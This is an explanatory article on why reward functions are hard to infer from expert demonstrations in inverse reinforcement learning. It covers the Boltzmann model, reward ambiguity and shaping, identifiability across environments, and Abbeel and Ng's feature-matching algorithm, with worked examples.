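# Why reward functions are hard to learn from expert demonstrations

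## Inferring what an expert wants from what the expert does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent is usually a person who is good at some task. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it.

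Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the founding paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent that has to do well in a particular domain. Researchers have since used IRL for both prediction and control. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) mentions route prediction for taxis and a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres. The helicopter learned them from a reward over 24 measured quantities, which an IRL program had inferred from an expert's flights.

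### The basic terms

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, with an open laptop in the way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar scene. The laptop's owner wants the arm to keep the cup away from the laptop in case of a spill, and would rather show the arm what to do than program it.

The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the state in a similar task with a seven-jointed arm. They cover the position and rotation of the arm's hand, the table, the laptop and a person nearby. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as a small turn of each joint. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. When the arm follows a policy across the desk, it produces a *trajectory*,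 the sequence of states and actions along the way. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show how the job should be done.

The reward function $r$ gives each state, or each state and action together, a number. The *return* of a trajectory adds these numbers up, usually with less weight on later ones:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

$\tau$ is the trajectory, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 for each step when the cup is well clear of the laptop and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a three-step trajectory in which the cup is too close at the first step and well clear at the next two has a return of $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$.

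A *feature* is a measured quantity that the reward may depend on. For an arm carrying a fragile coffee cup, the feature list in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has eight entries: the height of the arm's hand above the table, the tilt of the cup, and the distances to the laptop, the human, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Most people would care about the first few and ignore the fork. The simplest way to turn features into a reward is a weighted sum,

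$$r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s),$$

in which each $\phi_i$ is a feature and each $w_i$ a weight. This is a *linear reward*. Learning it means finding the $k$ weights, and a policy's average return under it depends only on the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average.

### Why learn a reward at all

Writing a reward function by hand often fails, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to explain why. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a dislike of changing lanes too often, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng write that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify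 a reward for "driving well". They add that a goal may be easy to state in English, such as "personal happiness", but a program needs it as a function of states.

In practice, engineers guess at a reward function, watch how the machine behaves, and adjust. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give it +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the car in the next lane, and −1 for an action that widens the difference. But a good merge also depends on the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and each distance needs another term and another round of tuning.

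The other alternative is to skip the reward and copy the expert's actions. *Behaviour cloning* pairs each situation in the demonstrations with the action the expert took there, and fits a policy that makes those actions as probable as possible. It is a serious competitor to learning a reward, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) places the robot models RT-2, OpenVLA and Diffusion Policy in this family. The same work lists three weaknesses. The demonstrations have to cover a wide range of tasks and surroundings. A small error can carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. And because the training aims only to match the demonstrator, it doesn't push the robot to do better.

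The argument for learning a reward is that a robot can optimise it again when the situation changes. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, an arm that replays the demonstrated motion may carry the coffee over the keyboard, but an arm with a reward for staying clear of the laptop can plan a new path. Abbeel and Ng appeal to a founding assumption of reinforcement learning, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy copied from the demonstrations may also cope well with a new laptop position, if it takes that position as an input and the demonstrations had the laptop in many places. Bobu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a copied policy works only in the conditions of its training because it links situations to actions without capturing why an action is desirable.

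*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the advantage is in small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The environments had the same reward function but different *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the state. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 unseen dynamics. Its score was its largest shortfall from the best achievable value, in hundredths, so lower is better.

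When the ten training environments differed from each other by similar amounts, a reward learned from all ten in rotation scored 3.15 (lower is better), and one learned when the program chose which environment to use next scored 2.86. Behaviour cloning scored 15.05, but it saw only one environment, and a reward learned from a single environment did even worse, at 18.18. RIME, an imitation method that learns one policy from experts in varied dynamics, scored 4.91. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of the demonstrations, with a smaller gain from learning a reward. In a second set, where the differences between environments were uneven, the reward learned in rotation scored 19.59, barely better than behaviour cloning at 20.01, but letting the program choose the environments improved the reward learner's score to 12.63.

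These conditions also favour learning a reward over copying the expert in two ways. The simulated expert behaved exactly as the learning method assumed, and the reward learners computed a new policy for each test environment, while the copying methods had to use one policy everywhere. Such replanning is the purpose of learning a reward, but it requires a model of the new environment or time to practise in it. A reasonable reading is that a reward transfers better than a policy when the demonstrations determine the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment.

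### The Boltzmann model

To infer a reward from behaviour, a program needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The obvious one is that the expert always picks the trajectory with the highest return. Real people wobble, hesitate and take detours, and under this assumption a single imperfect demonstration would rule out the true reward. Most methods therefore use a softer rule, the *Boltzmann model*, which Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write in terms of the return:

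$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\beta\, G(\tau')\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better trajectories are more probable, but worse ones are still possible. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours high returns.

Suppose there are only three ways to carry the cup. The straight path over the laptop has a return of 1, a path that skirts the laptop's edge has a return of 2, and a wide detour has a return of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentials of these returns are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which sum to 30.19. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the second row below.

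| $\beta$ | Over the laptop (return 1) | Past its edge (return 2) | Wide detour (return 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches perfect optimisation. Only differences in return matter. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of return makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable, whether the returns are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102. Doubling every return has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so some papers, including the one by Hwang and colleagues, leave $\beta$ out and use the scale of the reward instead.

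IRL uses the formula in reverse, to infer the reward from the demonstrated trajectory. Suppose the owner demonstrates the wide detour and there are two candidate rewards. One penalises closeness to the laptop and gives the returns above. The other rewards short paths and gives the same three trajectories returns of 3, 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the detour has a probability of 0.665 under the laptop reward and 0.090 under the short-path reward, so the demonstration favours the laptop reward by a factor of about 7.4. *Maximum entropy IRL* applies the same idea to a family of rewards and picks the one that makes all the demonstrations together most probable.

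The Boltzmann model is used partly for historical reasons. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) traces it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose axiom of choice implies that people pick an option with probability proportional to its desirability. The model follows if desirability is the exponential of reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a more principled argument. If we assume only that a person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount, the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann distribution. The smaller the shortfall, the larger $\beta$.

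The Boltzmann model has known faults, including two that affect inference. The first is that adding near-duplicates of one option lowers the probability of the others. Adding a second path past the laptop's edge, almost identical to the one in the table, lowers the probability of the wide detour from 0.665 to 0.534 at $\beta = 1$, though nothing about the person has changed. The *LESS is More* experiment looked for this effect in people, who chose between routes around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When other participants saw two more routes on the right, much like the one already there, 41% went left, while the Boltzmann model predicts 23%. This last comparison used only 37 people's choices, but the gap was statistically significant, and real trajectory spaces contain many near-duplicates.

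The Boltzmann model also wrongly treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward is fixed and known, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day with high confidence. But people have habits, and an IRL program that treats a habit as a preference will include it in the reward it learns.

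### Four claims about the difficulty

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Robotics: Science and Systems, July 2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues make four claims about why rewards are hard to learn from demonstrations.

1. Structured rewards are too restrictive. Many methods assume a linear reward over hand-chosen features. In the paper's example a robot plays mini-golf and controls the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward in speed and angle always has its maximum at the edge of the range, so no choice of weights makes a target in the middle the best one.
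2. Unstructured rewards need too much data. A neural network can represent almost any reward, including a great many wrong ones that fit the demonstrations equally well.
3. People demonstrate poorly on robots with many degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is an independent way of moving, usually one per joint. The arm with the cup has seven, and its owner has to coordinate all of them to show a clean path.
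4. People cannot easily put values on behaviour. The owner may know at once that one path is better than another and have no idea whether it deserves a 6 or an 8.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed asking people only which of two trajectories is better, then fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible model of the reward, to their answers.

Structured and unstructured rewards are two ends of one trade-off. Laidlaw and Dragan note that when an unstructured reward has enough capacity, learning it becomes equivalent to imitation. The robot would then lose the ability to act well in new places from little data, which was the reason for learning a reward.

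Both claims are still current. Bobu and colleagues restated them in their 2022 paper on features, as did Hwang and colleagues in 2025. These restatements are limited evidence, since Andreea Bobu is an author of both papers and each states the problem as background. The 2020 paper tests only part of what it asserts. Its experiments compare linear with flexible rewards, which bears on restrictiveness, but no person demonstrates a task in any of them. It cites earlier work on the difficulty with many-jointed robots and offers no experiment on the difficulty with numbers. Its ten participants began by giving each of eight golf targets a distinct score from 2 to 9, so people can evidently put numbers on some things. The four claims could be true or false independently of one another, so each is tested separately below.

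## Why the same demonstrations fit many reward functions

Even a program that knows exactly what an expert does in every state cannot work out the expert's reward function, because many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. Ng and Russell's founding paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describes the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. It calls the large size of this set degeneracy and treats it as a key issue in every version of the problem.

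### Ng and Russell's condition

Take a world with $n$ states in which the reward depends only on the state, so that a list $R$ of $n$ numbers describes it. Label the actions so that the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. For each action $a$, row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of the next state after taking $a$ in state $s$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a,$$

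where $I$ is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in every row.

The expert's *value* $V(s)$ is the average return the expert collects from state $s$ onwards. It equals the reward in $s$ plus the discounted average value of the next state, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and solving for $V$ gives $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Multiplying by $P_a$ gives the average value of the state that action $a$ leads to. The formula therefore requires the expert's action to lead to a state at least as valuable, on average, as the state any other action leads to. The reward of the current state drops out because the expert receives it whichever action they take.

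If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstrations, including this expert's.

### A corridor with three states

A corridor has a left end, a middle and a right end. The expert can step left or right, a step into a wall changes nothing, and the expert always steps right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of the three states are

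$$V_3 = 10R_3, \qquad V_2 = R_2 + 9R_3, \qquad V_1 = R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 8.1R_3.$$

Ng and Russell's condition requires $V_2 \ge V_1$ at the left end, $V_3 \ge V_1$ in the middle and $V_3 \ge V_2$ at the right end. These reduce to two inequalities:

$$R_3 \ge R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \ge R_1.$$

Infinitely many rewards satisfy both.

Now suppose the middle of the corridor has a side room that was locked during the demonstrations. The expert never went in, so the two inequalities do not constrain the room's reward $R_4$. Once the door is unlocked, an agent that enters the room stays there for good, which is worth $10R_4$, while walking on to the right end is worth $10R_3$. Every reward in the table fits the demonstrations perfectly.

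| Reward (left, middle, right, room) | A motive that would explain it | Best move from the middle, door open |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | Cares about nothing | Any |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Likes the right end | Right |
| (0, −5, 1, 0) | Likes the right end enough to cross an unpleasant middle | Right |
| (−1, 0, 0, 0) | Dislikes the left end | Right or door, equally |
| (−2, −2, −1, 0) | Dislikes the whole corridor, the right end least | Door |
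| (0, 0, 1, 2) | Likes the right end, and the room more | Door |

Subtracting 2 from the reward of each corridor state turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (−2, −2, −1, 0). This doesn't affect the best move while the door is locked, but it does once the door is open, because the room's reward is still 0. Giving unvisited states a default reward therefore amounts to guessing how the expert values them.

### Rescaling and shaping

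Two kinds of change to a reward function leave the optimal behaviour the same, regardless of the expert. The simpler is *rescaling*, which means multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to the reward in every state. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) compare this to choosing whether to count money in dollars or cents. They prove that two rewards that depend only on the state lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment only if one is a rescaling of the other.

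The second is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add its discounted change to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. No action can change this term because it depends only on the starting state. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

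In the corridor, take the reward (0, 0, 1) and let the potential be the number of steps from the left end, so $\Phi = (0, 1, 2)$. The shaped rewards are:

| Action | At the left end | In the middle | At the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Left | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

Walking right from the left end has a return of 8.1 under both rewards. But the shaped table looks like the reward of someone who enjoys walking right, while the original describes someone who wants to be at the right end.

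The difference matters if a program stores the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, as many IRL methods do, and then uses it in a new environment. Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that "right" now moves the agent left. Under the original reward, the agent presses "left" and walks to the right end. Under the shaped table, the best plan from the left end is to keep pressing "right" and pushing into the wall forever, collecting 0.9 at each step for a return of 9. Shaping would still be harmless if the program recalculated the added terms for the new controls, but it can't do that without a record of which part of the table was shaping.

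### Ambiguity that no demonstration removes

When researchers say that a flexible reward function needs more data, they may be describing any of three problems. The program may have seen too little of the expert, in which case more demonstrations of the same kind would help. They would not help if only demonstrations in a different environment could identify the reward function, or if no demonstration could.

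Rescaling is among the ambiguities that no demonstration can remove. Amin and Singh call these *representational* and regard them as superficial, since the rewards involved describe the same incentives. They include the all-zero reward in this class because it is consistent with every observation of a perfectly optimal expert, and they don't require the program to recover the reward of an expert whose true reward is zero. A noisier model of the expert handles this case more naturally. In the *entropy-regularised* model, a step-by-step relative of the Boltzmann model, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for keeping the choice of action random. An expert with zero reward would then take all actions equally often, so any visible preference rules that reward out. Fixing $\lambda$ also fixes the reward's units, leaving only the added constant unknown.

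A less trivial ambiguity comes from *exogenous* variables, parts of the state whose next value depends only on their own last value, such as the weather or stock market fluctuations. A sailor who hates a north wind for its own sake behaves just like one who enjoys it, because neither can change the wind. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the state contains such a variable, demonstrations from any number of experts in any number of environments cannot determine the reward, even up to a constant.

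All of this assumes that the program has a correct model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward. Without one, it also cannot distinguish the expert's goals from their mistakes.

### Ambiguity that another environment can remove

One demonstration with the door open would show whether the expert prefers the locked room to the right end, but no number of demonstrations with the door locked would show this. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental*. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It might also like a second square, $y$, a little, and choose a path through $y$ when that path is as short as any other. New walls reveal this preference, and in another maze, where $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$ instead.

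An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to estimate the reward function closely. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the list of candidates each time. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only like $\log(d/\epsilon)$, because one environment can test many states at once. Amin and Singh concede that real settings, such as a kitchen or a motorway, can't be rebuilt this freely, so they also tried mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. On a 10-by-10 grid with rewards of up to 10, the best result from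 a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what one environment leaves open. Suppose the expert follows the entropy-regularised model and the program knows the policy $\pi$ exactly. Then the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

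and $v$ can be any function of the state. The two terms with $v$ are potential-based shaping again, with $\Phi = -v$. In a world of 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and 100 entries remain free. Those 100 correspond to the values of the states: the behaviour doesn't show how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much lies in where it leads.

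A second expert with the same reward but in a different environment can make the reward identifiable. The reward has to satisfy the equation in both environments, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it. That leaves 400 linear equations for 200 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the values up to a constant, and the reward can then be calculated from them. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same false reward.

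Two experts with different discount factors can also be enough. In the corridor, an expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ goes right whether the rewards are (0, 0, 1) or (0, −5, 1). With $\gamma = 0.5$, an expert with the second set of rewards stays at the left end. Researchers can hardly set a person's discount factor, though, so changing the person's surroundings is usually more practical.

Rolland and colleagues devised a test for whether the environments differ enough. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank $2n - 1$, where the rank is the number of independent columns. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments passed. So did a pair of 100-state grids, where a move went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one grid and 20% in the other.

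They also show that a robot may not need to know the exact reward. Watching experts in two environments is enough to act well in a third if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a windy 400-state grid, the wind made the reward unidentifiable, as their theorem implies. But after four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, more experts added no information, and the learned reward led to the right policy under a new wind pattern. This helps explain why variety in the training environments mattered so much in the experiments of Villin and colleagues.

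These experiments used experts whose behavior matched the model exactly. Real programs also have to estimate how the environment behaves, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in those estimates can spoil the solution when two environments are nearly alike.

### Sampling error

The discussion so far assumed that the program had the expert's exact policy. In practice, it estimates the policy from counts. If the expert stepped right on 18 of 20 visits to a state, the estimated probability of stepping right there is 0.9. The error in these estimates does shrink with more demonstrations, provided they keep returning to every state that matters.

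Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first formal guarantee for learning a reward from estimated dynamics. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, they show that on the order of $n^2 \log(nk)$ samples are enough. The full version of the bound is

$$m \ge \frac{64\,H^2}{\alpha\beta^2}\,\ln\frac{4nk}{\delta}, \qquad H = \frac{1 - \gamma + \gamma n}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

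where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The result needs several assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the state.
- The program already knows the expert's optimal policy. The samples serve to estimate the transition probabilities.
- Some reward, scaled so that the sizes of its entries add up to 1, makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least $\beta$ in every state. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann model.) As $\beta$ approaches 0, the number of samples grows without limit.
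- Every state is reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least $\alpha$. The three-state corridor fails this, since its right end is two steps from its left end.

The bound counts sampled transitions, not demonstrations. The transition estimates have to cover every action, and an expert who always steps right supplies no data on what stepping left does, so the other actions have to be tried separately. The bound also grows faster than the figure $n^2$ suggests. With $k$ actions, the probabilities of all one-step moves from the start add up to $k$, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed $k/n$, and for a fixed number of actions the full bound grows at least as fast as $n^3$. Ten states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ give about 430 billion samples. That is a worst-case guarantee, and real problems may need far fewer. Even with that many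 samples, the program only finds *a* reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. It may be any reward in the corridor table except those, like the all-zero reward, that leave the expert indifferent between two actions. Abbeel and Ng's earlier sample bound, for linear rewards, also doesn't guarantee the true reward, only a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert's.

### Choosing from the feasible reward set

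The *feasible reward set* is the set of all rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. A robot needs a reward to act on, so a method needs a rule for choosing from the set, and that rule can affect the result as much as the data does.

Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in plain terms. The rule selects the reward that makes the expert's actions beat the next best ones by the widest margin, after subtracting a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. In the corridor with the door locked and rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the same demonstrations yield (−1, −1, 1) with no penalty, (0, 0, 1) with a penalty weight of 3, and the useless (0, 0, 0) with a weight of 4.

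*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups the rules in use by how they handle risk. Best-case methods plan with any reward in the feasible set, which works well if that reward is the true one. Worst-case methods look for the policy that loses least under the most unfavourable reward in the set, but they can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the average loss over the set. Because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, this is equivalent to planning with the set's average reward, called its *centroid*.

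The average, or centroid, of the set depends on how its rewards are weighted. The usual choice gives equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead bound the values and advantages that a reward produces, which gives each policy an equal share of the weight. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid is then 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For an entropy-regularised expert who can reach every state, it is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

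This centroid needs little data. If the expert's least-visited state appears in one trajectory in ten, there are 100 visited states and the permitted failure rate is 5%, the bound for an always-optimal expert is 76 trajectories, each with at least as many steps as the environment has states. The program then has the exact centroid, and more demonstrations don't change it. But the centroid rewards the agent for repeating the expert's actions, regardless of their purpose. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid whose arrow controls worked in reverse, and the agent largely replayed the expert's key presses. In the corridor with swapped controls, it would end up pressing "right" against the left wall. Repeating the expert's actions is a sensible default when nothing is known about the expert's purpose, but it fails here if the expert wanted to reach the right end.

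*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which behaviour cloning already provides, is always a reward function that fits an entropy-regularised expert. It also proves that every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The choice of reward therefore matters only when the dynamics or the discount factor changes, which is the situation that makes a reward worth learning. To pick a single reward, the method needs outside information, such as a known reward for doing nothing in each state. The resulting reward is unique, and it is correct if the outside information is correct.

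Restricting the form of the reward also adds outside information. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. With 400 states and two environments, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 that identification requires. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment. The matrix for this restricted problem had its full rank of 803, and they recovered the three weights exactly, with no undetermined constant.

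## Linear rewards over chosen features

A linear reward is easier to learn than a flexible one because the program only has to estimate $k$ averages, one for each feature, and then find a policy that roughly matches them. It does not have to work out how much the expert values every state.

### Matching the expert's features

Under a linear reward, the average return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\phi_i(s_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_i(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

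The weights are constants, so we can move them outside the average. This leaves the policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$, a list with one number $\mu_i(\pi)$ for each feature.

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has two features, which record at every step whether the cup is well clear of the laptop and whether the hand is low over the table (1 if so, 0 if not). With $\gamma = 0.9$, a feature that is always 1 has an expectation of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The owner's demonstrations average (6, 4), and some robot policy averages (5.8, 4.1). The robot's return then differs from the owner's by $-0.2w_1 + 0.1w_2$. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, this difference cannot exceed 0.2 in size, whether the owner likes a low hand, dislikes it or doesn't care. The robot does nearly as well as the owner by the owner's standard, without anyone having to learn the weights.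 The ambiguity between reward functions is therefore harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment of the demonstrations.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng turned this observation into an algorithm. It needs a routine that computes the best policy for any given reward, and it needs the feature expectations of each policy it finds. The projection method, the simpler of its two versions, works as follows.

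1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations. This is the first "mixture".
2. Subtract the mixture's feature expectations from the expert's, and use the differences as weights. The resulting reward favours whatever the robot has too little of and penalises whatever it has too much of.
3. Compute the best policy for this reward, and its feature expectations.
4. On the line between the old mixture and the new policy, find the point closest to the expert. This is the new mixture. Stop if its distance from the expert is at most $\epsilon$, and otherwise return to step 2.

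The robot carries out a mixture by picking one of the policies at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the policies' feature expectations, weighted by how often the robot picks each policy.

In the coffee example, suppose the robot starts with a policy at (0, 0), which holds the cup high above the laptop. Policy A, at (9, 2), keeps the cup away from the laptop but usually high, and policy B, at (2, 9), keeps it low but usually near the laptop. The owner's policy is at (6, 4).

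| Round | Weights tried | Best policy | New mixture | Distance from the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 7.21 |
| 1 | (6, 4) | A | (6.56, 1.46) | 2.60 |
| 2 | (−0.56, 2.54) | B | (5.29, 3.57) | 0.83 |

With $\epsilon = 1$ the algorithm stops here. The robot follows A in about 53% of runs, B in 28% and the starting policy in 19%. The last weights the algorithm tried penalise staying clear of the laptop, because the mixture after round 1 had slightly too much clearance. They correct the robot's behaviour but describe the owner's wishes poorly, since the owner stays clear more often than not.

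The other version, the max-margin method, changes step 2. It picks the weights, with a Euclidean length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points. Both versions stop after on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ rounds, and they converged at similar speeds in Abbeel and Ng's tests. Instead of using a random mixture of the policies, a person can inspect them and choose one, since at least one must perform within $\epsilon$ of the expert.

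### How many demonstrations the guarantee needs

The program doesn't know the expert's feature expectations, so it estimates them by averaging over $m$ demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's proof bounds the error of these averages. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, does too. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its true value, then gives for each feature

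$$P\big((1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| > \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 m}.$$

The chance that at least one of the $k$ estimates is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $k$ times as large. Abbeel and Ng then allow half of the tolerance $\epsilon$ for estimation error and the other half for the algorithm's imperfect match. They measure the error as a Euclidean distance, which can be up to $\sqrt{k}$ times the largest error in any single feature. Every feature therefore has to be accurate to within $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Inserting this into Hoeffding's inequality and limiting the chance of failure to $\delta$ gives

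$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, no return can exceed 10, so $\epsilon = 1$ allows a loss of a tenth of that limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 19,000 trajectories for 15 features and about 44 million when each cell of a 128-by-128 grid has its own feature. Linearity places no real restriction on the reward in the second case, because one weight per cell can represent any reward that depends only on the cell.

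### The bound against the experiments

In Abbeel and Ng's best-known experiment, one of them drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles, giving the algorithm one trajectory per style. The styles included avoiding other cars, hitting as many as possible, and staying in the middle lane regardless of other cars. The car moved at a fixed speed, faster than the traffic. Five of the 15 features recorded which lane the car was in, counting the verge on each side as a lane, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

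In the table below, the feature rows show the share of time that the car spent in each condition.

| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice" demonstration | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Learned weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| "Nasty" demonstration | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
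| Learned policy | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Learned weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |

All five learned policies looked like the demonstrated driving styles. The match was looser in places, such as the nasty driver's choice of lane, and the nice driver's preference for the middle lane over the left is almost absent from the weights. There was no true reward, so nobody could measure how much the learned policies lost, and a person chose among the candidates. The experiment is good evidence that 15 averages can capture a driving style, but it doesn't test the bound.

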